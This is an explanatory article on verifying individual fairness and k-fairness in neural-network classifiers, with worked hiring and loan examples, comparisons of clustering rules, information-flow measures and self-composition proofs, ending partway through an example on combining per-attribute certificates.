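# Certifying individual fairness and k-fairness in neural networks

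## Individual discrimination in a neural network

Lenders, employers and courts use neural networks to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. A network discriminates against an individual when changing only a protected attribute, such as race or sex, changes that person's outcome. Certifying individual fairness means proving mathematically that no such person exists in a stated range of inputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer notion, k-fairness, which grades violations by how many distinct outcomes one person could receive across all protected groups. In that paper, k is the number of clusters of outcomes, not the number of protected attributes.

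Most of the networks in this literature are small and feed-forward. They take numbers describing a person, pass them through layers of units, and output a score. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A rule then turns the score into a label, such as hire or reject. With two labels, the rule is usually a threshold. With more, the network produces one score per label, and the rule picks the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights, and certification then treats them as fixed.

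Protected attributes are the inputs that should not affect the outcome, and the rest, such as income or work experience, are unprotected. Let x be a person's unprotected attributes and z a protected combination, meaning one setting of all the protected attributes. For example, two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands give m = 3 protected attributes and K = 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 protected combinations. Pairing one x with each of the K combinations produces a counterfactual set, which contains K versions of the same person that differ only in protected attributes.

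### Where the idea came from

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make this precise they assumed a distance d between people, specific to the task, and a classifier M that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. Fairness then requires, for every two people p and q,

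D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. If the distance between two loan applicants is 0.1, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points (taking D to be the ordinary statistical distance). Nearly everything hangs on d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, and they conceded that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework.

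*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) does not use the metric. It tests a program by experiment, for example by running it on an applicant and then running it again with only the applicant's race changed. If the outputs differ, race caused the difference. The test only compares outputs, so it does not require knowing the right decision for either applicant. The paper's tool, Themis, estimates a causal discrimination score, which is the share of inputs for which some change to the chosen attributes changes the output. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes individual discrimination, which later testing tools search for, as an adaptation of this experiment.

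The experiment can also be expressed in the older framework. If d is 0 between members of the same counterfactual set and 1 between any other pair, the inequality requires identical treatment within each set but does not constrain treatment across sets.

Group fairness, by contrast, compares averages, such as the shares of two racial groups that get a loan. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a lender can score a perfect 0 on group discrimination while treating otherwise identical applicants differently by race, if the differences cancel out.

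### Three definitions

The plainest definition requires equal labels. Writing L for the label, for every x and all protected combinations z and z′:

L(x, z) = L(x, z′).

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, and Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, both work with this version. A violation is a label flip.

Akash and colleagues compare scores instead. Writing F for the score, their definition requires that for every x, z and z′

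|F(x, z) − F(x, z′)| ≤ ε,

where the tolerance ε is the largest score gap that still counts as equal treatment.

The remaining definition goes back to labels but widens the circle of people to compare. It grants each unprotected attribute i a similarity allowance αᵢ, and requires

L(x, z) = L(x′, z′) whenever z ≠ z′ and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ αᵢ for every i.

In Biswas and Rajan's example, a network would still count as biased if it gave different labels to two people of different races whose ages differ by five years. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) gives a scheme general enough to cover all of these. It limits how far two people may differ in each attribute, with an infinite limit for protected attributes and a zero or small one for the others, and it also sets a limit for the output. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*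 (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) replaces the separate input limits with a single distance that can account for correlations between attributes. John, Biswas, Benussi and their co-authors use ε for the allowance on inputs, whereas Akash and colleagues use it for the tolerance on outputs, which is its only meaning here.

Neither equal labels nor a bounded score gap implies the other. Suppose the score is a probability, the threshold is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. Two members of a counterfactual set with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 receive different labels although their gap is only 0.02. Scores of 0.60 and 0.90 lead to the same label although their gap is 0.30, six times the tolerance. Which definition matters more depends on how the score is used. If the lender acts only on the label, the harm comes from receiving a different label. If a loan officer sees the score, or the lender uses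 it to set an interest rate, the difference between 0.60 and 0.90 is serious even though both applicants are approved.

The similarity allowance makes the fairness requirement much stricter. Suppose two applicants count as similar when their experience differs by at most one year. A woman with three years must then receive the same label as a man with four, who must receive the same label as a woman with five, and so on to the end of the scale. If this holds for everybody, the label cannot depend on experience at all. Even a network that does not take sex as an input would fail if it accepted only applicants with at least four years, because the woman with three years and the man with four would get different labels. So a label change found under an allowance can be attributed to a protected attribute only after a second run with the unprotected difference removed. One way to keep the allowance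 but still let labels depend on experience is to bound the difference in scores instead of requiring equal labels, since small differences can add up along the chain. Another is to impose the requirement only around a finite list of people, as *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does.

Leaving protected attributes out of the inputs trivially satisfies the equal-label and score-gap definitions. This is probably the greatest weakness of those definitions, because race can still influence the output through a postcode, as Monjezi and colleagues note. Galhotra and colleagues cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery, which left out minority neighbourhoods even though it did not consider race explicitly. A network that gives everyone the same answer also passes under all three definitions, so passing is no evidence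 that a network is good at its task. Zhang and Sun use such a network, with every weight at zero, to prove that a fair starting point for training exists. Because it can hardly learn from there, they suggest starting from small random weights instead and using a verifier to confirm that the untrained network is fair.

### A hiring network, worked by hand

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a paper on proving fairness by bounding a network's outputs, use a toy network small enough to check with pencil and paper. It has three inputs: an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, sex x₂ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. Sex is the protected attribute. Two hidden units feed one output:

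h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The applicant gets the job if o is above 0. There are 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants and therefore 30 pairs who differ only in sex.

Suppose a woman and a man both have an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. For the woman, h₁ = 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 and h₂ = −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0, so o = 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12 and she gets the job. For the man, h₁ = 6.1 and h₂ = 1.7, so o = 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and he does not. The scores for all 30 pairs, calculated the same way, are listed below with the woman's first, the man's second, and label flips in bold.

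| Interview score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40 / 0.00** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
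| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

The outcome differs within six pairs, and in all six the woman gets the job and the man does not. Changing an applicant's sex therefore changes the outcome for 12 of the 60 applicants, which gives a causal discrimination score of 0.2.

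The weights show why the effect of sex is uneven. Being male adds 0.5 to the sum inside h₁, which raises the final score by 0.1, and 0.7 to the sum inside h₂. Where h₂ is active for both sexes, as in 21 of the 30 pairs, the second increase lowers the score by 0.7, so the man scores 0.6 lower than the woman. Where the sum inside h₂ is negative for both, as with an interview score of 5 and no experience, the ReLU sets h₂ to zero and the man scores 0.1 higher. The effect thus depends on the applicant's other attributes, whereas in a linear model it would be the same for everyone and could be read off a single weight. In a network with hundreds of units, nobody can see by inspection where the effect is large.

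This table also contains both kinds of mismatch between labels and gaps. With a tolerance of 0.5, the pair with an interview score of 1 and no experience flips even though its gap is only 0.4. Sixteen pairs exceed the tolerance, with a gap of 0.6, and do not flip. The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured in raw scores or probabilities, so a tolerance means little unless it specifies which one it applies to. The raw scores 0.12 and −0.48 differ by 0.6, as do 2.52 and 1.92. After a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a raw score into a probability, the first gap is about 0.15 and the second only about 0.05.

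Widening the similarity allowance so that experience can differ by one year raises the number of flipped pairs from six to sixteen. One of the new pairs consists of a woman with an interview score of 2 and three years of experience (0.72) and a man with the same interview score and four years of experience (−0.04). A man with the same interview score and experience as the woman gets the job.

One of the original six flips depends on how a score of exactly 0 is labelled. The man with an interview score of 1 and no experience has h₁ = 2.5 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives him a score of exactly 0. Kim and colleagues give the positive label only to scores above 0, so he is turned down and the pair flips. Ma and colleagues give it to scores of 0 and above, which leaves five flips. Biswas and Rajan's solver condition requires one score strictly below 0 and the other strictly above, so it would also exclude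 this pair. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, −0.2 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.5, so his score becomes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and he gets the job.

### One person or everyone

Checking a single applicant in the hiring network takes two runs, or K runs in general. Zhang and Sun call this local individual fairness. A certificate normally has to establish the global property, that the requirement holds for every x in the domain. The global property implies the local one for each person, but local fairness for one person does not imply global fairness. The pair with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience both get the job, but we cannot infer from this how the network treats the pair with a score of 1 and three years. We could check every pair in this example because there were only 30. Ten unprotected attributes with ten values each would make ten billion counterfactual sets,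 and a single real-valued attribute would make the number infinite.

Many existing methods for verifying neural networks address robustness rather than fairness. The user supplies a particular input, such as a photograph, and the verifier tries to prove that no small change to it alters the label. Because the input is fixed and the changes are small, the verifier can use approximations that are accurate near that input. In a fairness problem, as Benussi and colleagues stress, both people are unknown and range over the whole input space, so these local approximations no longer apply.

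Enlarging the neighbourhood does not help, because once it covers the entire domain, robustness requires the same label for everyone. The hiring network accepts both applicants with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience, and rejects both with a score of 1 and five years of experience. This is compatible with fairness but not with robustness over the entire domain. Kim and colleagues nevertheless used a robustness verifier by merging two copies of a network into one, with one copy for each protected group. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but could not determine how much of the population was affected.

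### Certificates, counterexamples and undecided cases

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes auditing from verification. Auditing searches for a counterexample, or witness, which is a concrete pair or set of inputs that violates the fairness definition. Anyone with access to the network can confirm a counterexample by running the network on those inputs. Verification tries to prove that no counterexample exists, and a certificate is such a proof for a stated input domain and definition.

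Both qualifications matter. The table certifies equal labels for applicants with an interview score of 3 or more, since none of those 18 pairs flips. But if the employer raises the threshold from 0 to 1.1, the original six flips disappear and five new ones appear, all among those 18 pairs.

Often a verifier reaches neither result and leaves the case undecided. It may run out of time, or its bounds on the output may be too loose to determine the sign of the score. Papers also define "falsified" differently. Kim and colleagues use it only for a region in which every pair receives different labels, so by their definition the hiring network as a whole is undecided, despite its six known counterexamples. Zhang and Sun, like most others, would call it falsified.

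A verifier is sound if the network is fair whenever the verifier reports that it is. It is complete if it always finishes with an answer and every counterexample it reports is genuine. John and colleagues define the terms this way for fairness, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives nearly the same definitions for network verification in general. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead makes genuine counterexamples a requirement of soundness, so completeness requires only an answer in finite time. A verifier that sometimes reports false counterexamples but never wrongly reports that a network is fair is therefore sound under the first definition and unsound under the second.

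Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "undecided" to every question is sound. Zhang and Sun point out that passing a sound verifier is sufficient but not necessary for fairness, so a network that fails to get a certificate may still be fair.

Many verifiers are incomplete by design. John and colleagues, for instance, let whole-number attributes such as age take fractional values, which makes the problem easier to solve. The enlarged domain still includes every real applicant, so a proof of fairness over it also holds for them. But a counterexample might involve someone aged 34.6, and the violation can vanish when the age is changed back to a whole number. When that happens, their verifier rejects the counterexample and keeps searching, possibly without end.

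## What k counts in k-discrimination and k-fairness

A label flip shows that two versions of one person receive different outcomes, but not how the network treats the other versions. With 40 combinations of protected attribute values, a network might treat 39 versions alike and one differently, or it might give all 40 clearly different scores. Both networks can fail equal-label and score-gap definitions, which don't distinguish between the two cases. Akash and colleagues introduced k-discrimination partly to rank such cases, because testing tools can generate hundreds of thousands of violations and developers need to know which to look at first.

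### Clusters, combinations and attributes

For a person with unprotected attributes x, the network produces K outputs, one for each member of the counterfactual set. These outputs are grouped into clusters, where outputs in the same cluster count as the same outcome, and k(x) is the number of clusters. A network is k-discriminant if k(x) ≥ k for at least one x in the domain. Otherwise it is k-fair, meaning k(x) ≤ k − 1 for every x.

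Suppose age is the only protected attribute and has nine bands. For one applicant, the network's scores across the nine bands are 0.12, 0.13, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.56, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59. With a tolerance of 0.05, these form three clusters, near 0.12, 0.33 and 0.58. Here m = 1, K = 9 and k(x) = 3. If the scores were instead 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, k(x) would be 9, and m would still be 1.

The number of attributes m is therefore a poor guide to k. A network with three protected attributes has k(x) = 1 for everyone if it ignores all three. The only upper limit on k is K, because K outputs can form at most K clusters. In the census data that Monjezi and colleagues used, two sexes, five racial categories and nine age bands give K = 90. In their bank-marketing data, the only protected attribute is age, in nine bands, so K = 9. HyFair, the tool that Akash and colleagues built to search for large k, found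 all nine clusters in three networks trained on bank data.

One of their illustrations departs from the formal definition. It describes ten loan applicants with "nearly identical qualifications", such as credit scores within 1% of each other, who received very different approval probabilities. The definition makes no allowance for small differences in qualifications. If it did, differences in credit score could add to the count.

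### Why a higher level is a weaker guarantee

A 2-fair network is k-fair for every larger k, because 2-fairness means k(x) ≤ 1 for every x, and 1 ≤ k − 1 whenever k ≥ 2. The same reasoning shows that fairness at any level implies fairness at every higher level. For example, a 3-fair network is also 5-fair, because if k(x) never exceeds 2, it never exceeds 4.

A network that is k-fair for a larger k may not be k-fair for a smaller one. Suppose four versions of one applicant, differing only in race, receive scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, while every other applicant's score is the same regardless of race. This network is 5-fair, because no applicant's scores form five clusters, but it is not 4-fair, 3-fair or 2-fair. A lender's network can therefore be certified as 5-fair and still treat the same person in four different ways depending on race. The name is easy to misread, since "5-fair" sounds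 fairer than "2-fair".

The largest k(x) over the domain, k\*, determines whether a network is fair at each level. The network is k-discriminant at every level from 2 to k\* and k-fair at every level above k\*. So once Akash and colleagues know that a network is not 2-fair, they look for k\*.

Some levels of k-fairness are trivial, since every network is (K + 1)-fair. If the outcome is a binary label, k\* is at most 2 and every network is 3-fair, so only level 2 is worth certifying. Larger values of k need an outcome with more possible values, such as five credit grades or a numerical score. Akash and colleagues introduce their subject through binary classifiers, but they can report values far above 2 because they count clusters among scores between 0 and 1.

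The definition above requires k or more clusters, but Akash and colleagues' formula sets the number of clusters equal to k. If we take this to mean exactly k, a network that gives one person five clusters and everybody else one would be 5-discriminant but not 2-discriminant, so it would be 2-fair without being 5-fair. This contradicts their remark that 2-fairness implies all the other levels. It also conflicts with their separate definition of 2-discrimination, which requires only that some pair of scores differ by more than the tolerance. Both conflicts can be resolved because the formula does not require the K protected combinations to be different. We can repeat some and omit others to pick exactly two of a person's five clusters, so "exactly k" amounts to "at least k".

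### When two scores count as one outcome

Whether two scores count as the same outcome depends on a clustering rule, whereas labels can be compared directly. Akash and colleagues describe their rule in two ways. In the definition, they suggest using the tolerance ε to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. When they describe their algorithm, they treat outputs as distinct if they differ by more than 5 percentage points. These rules can give different values of k for the same person. The comparison below is not in their paper or in that of Monjezi and colleagues, but it needs only arithmetic.

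Counting outcomes by bin can separate scores that are almost equal. With bins 0.05 wide, 0.049 falls in the first bin and 0.051 in the second, so they count as two outcomes although they differ by only 0.002. The edge of a bin works like the threshold for a label, and a binary label with a threshold of 0.5 is the special case of two bins, each 0.5 wide.

We could avoid these edges by linking any two scores within ε of each other and treating every connected chain as one cluster, but a cluster could then span a wide range of scores. With a tolerance of 0.05, the scores 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and so on would form a single cluster. With nine age bands, the lowest and highest scores in one cluster could differ by 0.40. A network could pass as 2-fair under this rule while giving one age group a 50% chance of approval and another a 90% chance.

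A better rule is to let k(x) be the largest number of outputs that are pairwise more than ε apart. Two such outputs exist exactly when the score gap exceeds ε somewhere, so 2-fairness matches the score-gap definition. k(x) is also easy to compute by sorting the scores from lowest to highest, keeping the lowest, then keeping each score that is more than ε above the last one kept, and counting the scores kept.

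The three rules give the following counts for a tolerance of 0.05.

| Scores in the counterfactual set | Bins | Chains | Pairwise more than ε apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049, 0.051 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.12, 0.47, 0.83 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The chain count never exceeds the pairwise count, because scores from different chains are more than ε apart. The pairwise count never exceeds the bin count, because scores more than ε apart cannot share a bin. The bin count is at most twice the pairwise count. If one score is taken from every second occupied bin, in order, any two of these scores have at least one whole bin between them, so they are more than ε apart. Someone whose versions occupy 20 bins therefore has at least ten scores that are all more than ε apart.

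The choice of rule affects what a certificate proves. If a solver proves that no score gap exceeds 0.05, a person's scores can still fall on both sides of a bin edge, so under the bin rule they may occupy two bins but never three. The proof therefore establishes k-fairness from level 3 upwards but not at level 2. Akash and colleagues define 2-fairness by the score gap and higher levels by clusters, and they claim that 2-fairness implies fairness at all higher levels. Under the bin rule, this claim holds only if 2-fairness keeps its score-gap definition and the other levels start at 3. The pairwise rule needs no such exception.

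Monjezi and colleagues had used a rule close to the pairwise one. Under their rule, two scores more than ε apart may not share a cluster. This alone does not determine k, since every score could have its own cluster. If we also require the fewest clusters possible, the number of clusters equals the pairwise count, because each score kept by the sorting procedure starts one cluster. This equality depends on the output being a single number. With three classes, the output is a vector of probabilities, and five such vectors could lie at the corners of a regular pentagon whose sides are at most ε long and whose diagonals are longer than ε. Among any three corners, at least two are within ε of each other, so the pairwise count is 2, but the clustering rule requires three clusters.

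The tolerance ε also limits how large k can get. Monjezi and colleagues take the maximum number of clusters to be the smaller of 1/ε and K. They set ε to 0.025, which allows up to 40 clusters for the census data, and found about 36 in an hour of searching, averaged over ten runs. Akash and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which allows at most 20. A reported k means little without its tolerance, because a k of 20 may be the maximum under one tolerance and half the maximum under another.

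This limit may explain an apparent inconsistency in Akash and colleagues' paper. They define K as the number of protected groups and give it as 90 for one of the census networks, but then set K to 20 throughout the experiments. The 20 is probably the number of bins. Their highest counts fit this explanation, with 20 for the census networks and 9 for the bank networks, where the nine age bands are the tighter limit. Neither paper confirms this explanation. If they instead tried only 20 of the 90 protected combinations, their reported maxima would be lower bounds, because the untried combinations might have added clusters.

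### Protected information in bits

Akash and colleagues credit the idea of k-discrimination to DICE, a testing tool that Monjezi and colleagues built. DICE measures, in bits, how much information about the protected attributes the network uses for one person. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Imagine an observer who knows the network and a person's unprotected attributes x, but not the person's protected combination. All K combinations are equally likely, so the observer's uncertainty is log₂ K bits. Now the observer learns which cluster the person's score belongs to. If that cluster contains nᵢ of the K combinations, log₂ nᵢ bits of uncertainty remain. The Shannon measure is the average reduction:

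Q₁(x) = log₂ K − Σᵢ (nᵢ/K) log₂ nᵢ.

The min-entropy measure considers instead the observer's chance of guessing the combination correctly in one try. Before seeing the score, the chance is 1/K. Afterwards it is 1/nᵢ in cluster i, and the person belongs to that cluster with probability nᵢ/K. The sizes cancel, so each cluster contributes 1/K to the overall chance, which is k(x)/K. Seeing the outcome has multiplied the chance by k(x), and the measure is the logarithm of this factor:

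Q∞(x) = log₂ k(x).

The number of clusters and the min-entropy thus measure the same thing on different scales. Doubling the number of clusters, whether from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20, adds one bit.

Monjezi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the measures by comparing four people. Their example uses two sexes, two races and four age groups, which make 16 protected combinations, or 4 bits.

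| Sizes of the clusters | k(x) | Shannon measure | Min-entropy measure | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4/16 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.875 bits | 2.32 bits | 5/16 |
| sixteen clusters of 1 | 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16/16 |

Four clusters of four arise if, for example, the score depends only on the age group. Learning the cluster then reveals the age group but not sex or race, so 2 of the 4 bits of uncertainty remain. Clusters of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 arise if everyone of one race gets the same outcome, while within the other race one sex gets a second outcome and the other sex gets outcomes that depend on age. The remaining uncertainty is then (8/16) × 3 + (4/16) × 2 + (2/16) × 1 = 2.125 bits, since the clusters of one leave none. The Shannon measure is therefore 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits, whereas min-entropy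 gives log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits.

The two measures rank these cases in opposite order. Monjezi and colleagues prefer min-entropy because they consider the discrimination in the five-cluster case more "subtle, complex, and significant". That is a judgement about what should count as severe. One could argue the opposite, because half of the person's versions receive the same outcome in the five-cluster case, while each version in the four-cluster case shares its outcome with only three others. Min-entropy is better suited to finding out how many ways the network can treat one person, and the Shannon measure to finding out how much the outcome typically reveals.

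Neither measure accounts for the distance between clusters. If a person's versions score either 0.02 or 0.98, then k(x) = 2. If another person's versions score 0.60, 0.66 or 0.72, then k(x) = 3 with a tolerance of 0.05. The second case is worse by k alone, even though a threshold of 0.5 would approve all its versions, while in the first case the loan depends entirely on the protected attributes. DICE's search uses the distance between clusters only to break ties. It maximises k(x) + (1 − e^(−0.1δ)), where δ is the largest distance between clusters. The term in brackets is always below 1, so one extra cluster outweighs any difference in distance. When k is used to decide which violations to fix first, the widest score gap is therefore worth checking too.

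### Protected attributes as secrets

The entropy measures come from computer security, where researchers study how much of a program's secret input an attacker can learn from its output. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, compare a login program, which reveals only whether a guess matches the password, with a program that prints the password. Both leak information about the password, but the second leaks far more. A program that leaks nothing satisfies non-interference, meaning that changing the secret input never changes the output while the public input stays the same.

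If the protected attributes are treated as secret and the unprotected attributes as public, non-interference becomes the equal-label definition of fairness. Teuber and Beckert (2023) develop this correspondence in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* and apply existing security tools to fairness questions. For example, they analysed the German government's program for calculating wage tax, which takes a person's religious affiliation as an input because it also calculates church tax. The program is about 1,500 lines of ordinary Java code and has 35 inputs, too many to test exhaustively. Using an automatic tool, they proved that religion does not affect the wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023. They left extending such tools to machine learning for future work.

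Teuber and Beckert also explain why it makes sense to treat all protected groups as equally likely, as DICE does. Suppose 98% of applicants belong to one group. An attacker trying to infer an applicant's group would nearly always guess that one, whatever the outcome, so the attacker's success rate can be the same whether the program rejects every member of the minority or only some. This is harmless for security because the attacker has learned nothing useful, but using that success rate to measure fairness would hide discrimination against small groups.

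Fairness spread is a measure for binary decisions, derived by assuming equal group probabilities. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, it is the share of people whose decision depends on their group, which equals the average of k(x) − 1. If all combinations of unprotected attributes are equally common, fairness spread also equals the causal discrimination score of Galhotra and colleagues, which is 0.2 for the hiring network.

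Their loan examples show that k\*, the largest k, describes the worst-treated person but not how many people are affected. They use ten age groups and ten equally common credit scores to compare two programs, both with k\* = 2. One program decides by age group alone, so the outcome depends on age at every credit score and the fairness spread is 1. The other requires a higher credit score from older applicants, which makes a difference only for credit scores of 6 and 7, and its fairness spread is 0.2. That spread rises to 0.3 if 30% of applicants have those credit scores.

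### How many copies of the network a proof needs

Security research also classifies properties by how many runs are needed to expose a violation. A property is k-safety if, whenever a program violates it, some set of at most k runs is enough to prove the violation. Here k counts runs, not clusters. Non-interference is 2-safety but not 1-safety, because one run cannot show that changing the secret would have changed the output.

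Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that N + 1 runs are enough, and fewer are not, to refute the claim that a program produces at most N different outputs for any fixed public input. The runs must all have the same public input and different outputs. They state the result in bits, where refuting a bound of q on the program's channel capacity takes ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs. For these programs, channel capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of different outputs for any one public input, which in fairness terms is log₂ k\*.

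Since k-fairness allows at most k − 1 outcomes, it takes k runs to refute. The k in "k-fair" and the k in "k-safety" thus happen to agree, provided that there are at least k protected combinations. Under the pairwise rule, k-fairness requires that for every x and all protected combinations z₁, …, z_k,

|F(x, zᵢ) − F(x, zⱼ)| ≤ ε for some i ≠ j.

k-fairness means that among any k versions of a person, at least two receive scores within the tolerance of each other. For k = 2, this is the score-gap definition.

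A solver can check the condition by self-composition, which joins k copies of the program and gives them the same public input but separate secret inputs. The solver then looks for a case in which all k outputs differ from one another. If there is none, the program has at most k − 1 different outputs for each public input. For a neural network and k = 2, this is the two-copy encoding, a solver problem that contains the network twice, with shared unprotected inputs and separate protected inputs.

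Akash and colleagues give a different number of copies for level k. They construct up to k + 1 and check whether the outputs form fewer than k + 1 clusters. This establishes that there are at most k clusters, which is (k + 1)-fairness as defined above. Yet their encoding for 2-fairness uses two copies, not three. The discrepancy disappears if we distinguish proving k-fairness, which takes k copies, from proving "at most k clusters", which takes k + 1.

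Each copy adds its own hidden units, so a network with 100 hidden units becomes a problem with 200 units at level 2 and 2,000 at level 20. Akash and colleagues regard proofs for large k as intractable, so they use solvers only for 2-fairness. They look for larger k by random search, which can show that a network is k-discriminant but not that it is k-fair.

*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) makes the asymmetry precise for loop-free programs with true-or-false variables. For a fixed N, showing that a program has more than N outputs is NP-complete, so a solution is easy to check once found. Showing that it has at most N is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check. Non-interference is also coNP-complete, so by this classification a fixed higher level is no harder than level 2, although the formula a solver has to handle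 grows with every copy. If N is part of the input, both problems become PP-hard, which researchers believe to be harder still. These results do not cover ReLU networks with real-valued inputs.

The number of runs required is another reason to prefer some definitions of k over others. Under the chain rule, scores of 0.50 and 0.58 form two clusters, but a third version of the person scoring 0.54 would merge them into one. Because a later run could merge the clusters found in any partial set, one generally has to run all K versions. Under the bin and pairwise rules, additional runs can only add clusters, so k well-chosen runs are enough to show that there are at least k.

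Reading the definition as "exactly k" causes a similar problem, since one must also show that there is no further cluster. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a logic for proving properties of several program runs at once, notes that a finite set of runs can refute an upper bound on the number of outputs, but not a combined lower and upper bound.

The Shannon measure is harder to bound than the number of clusters. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that a fixed upper bound on it is not a k-safety property for any k, because further runs with a repeated output can lower the measure. In the example with 16 protected combinations, suppose five runs produce five different outcomes. The min-entropy measure is then at least 2.32 bits, whatever the other eleven versions receive. The Shannon measure could still be anywhere from 1.31 bits, if all eleven join one existing cluster, to 4 bits, if each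 forms its own. For one person, K runs are enough to check the bound, but with the census data that means 90 runs instead of five.

Averages over people raise the same difficulty. Yasuoka and Terauchi showed that a bound on min-entropy leakage is also not a k-safety property when the measure averages over public inputs, as fairness spread does. Two runs are enough to prove that one applicant's decision depends on race, but no fixed number of runs is enough, for populations of every size, to prove that this is true of more than 1% of applicants.

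## Which protected attributes a certificate covers

A lender with m protected attributes can obtain m separate certificates or one joint certificate. A separate certificate for sex covers every pair of applicants who differ in sex but match in everything else, including race and age. Kim and colleagues define individual fairness this way, for one protected attribute at a time. A joint certificate covers every pair in a counterfactual set, including a young white woman and an older black man with the same income. "Fair for three protected attributes" could describe either kind of certificate. Whether the two kinds are equivalent depends on the definition of equal treatment and on which protected combinations the domain includes.

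A joint certificate for several protected attributes implies the separate certificates for each attribute, because it covers every pair of inputs that they cover. Galhotra and colleagues proved a more general version of this for their causal discrimination score, showing that allowing more attributes to change never lowers the score. Deriving a joint certificate from separate ones takes more work.

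### Changing one attribute at a time

If fairness means exactly equal labels and every protected combination is allowed, m separate certificates add up to a joint one. To prove this, take any two protected combinations, z = (z₁, …, z_m) and z′ = (z′₁, …, z′_m), and turn the first into the second one attribute at a time:

(z₁, z₂, …, z_m) → (z′₁, z₂, …, z_m) → (z′₁, z′₂, …, z_m) → … → (z′₁, z′₂, …, z′_m).

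Each step changes at most one attribute, so the certificate for that attribute guarantees the label stays the same. After m steps, L(x, z) = L(x, z′). For example, a black woman of 30 gets the same label as a black man of 30, who gets the same label as a white man of 30, who gets the same label as a white man of 60.

Each separate certificate must hold for all values of the other protected attributes. If the certificate for sex covered only white applicants, the first step in the example would fail. The proof still works if similar individuals may also differ in their unprotected attributes by a permitted amount, because we can make that entire change in the first step that changes a protected attribute.

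Certificates add up in this way, but discrimination scores above zero do not. Suppose a network uses three binary protected attributes and rejects exactly one of the eight combinations. Changing only the first attribute alters the outcome for two of the eight versions of a person, so its causal discrimination score is 0.25. The second and third attributes have the same score. If all three may change together, every version has a counterpart with a different outcome, so the joint score is 1, while the separate scores sum to only 0.75.

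In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) state that a system can be individually fair for each of two attributes but unfair for the pair, which appears to contradict the proof. Their example is a set of 680 training records with the following shares of positive outcomes.

| | First attribute: value 1 | First attribute: value 2 | Both values |
|---|---|---|---|
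| Second attribute: value 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Second attribute: value 2 | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Both values | 270 of 340 (79%) | 270 of 340 (79%) | 540 of 680 (79%) |

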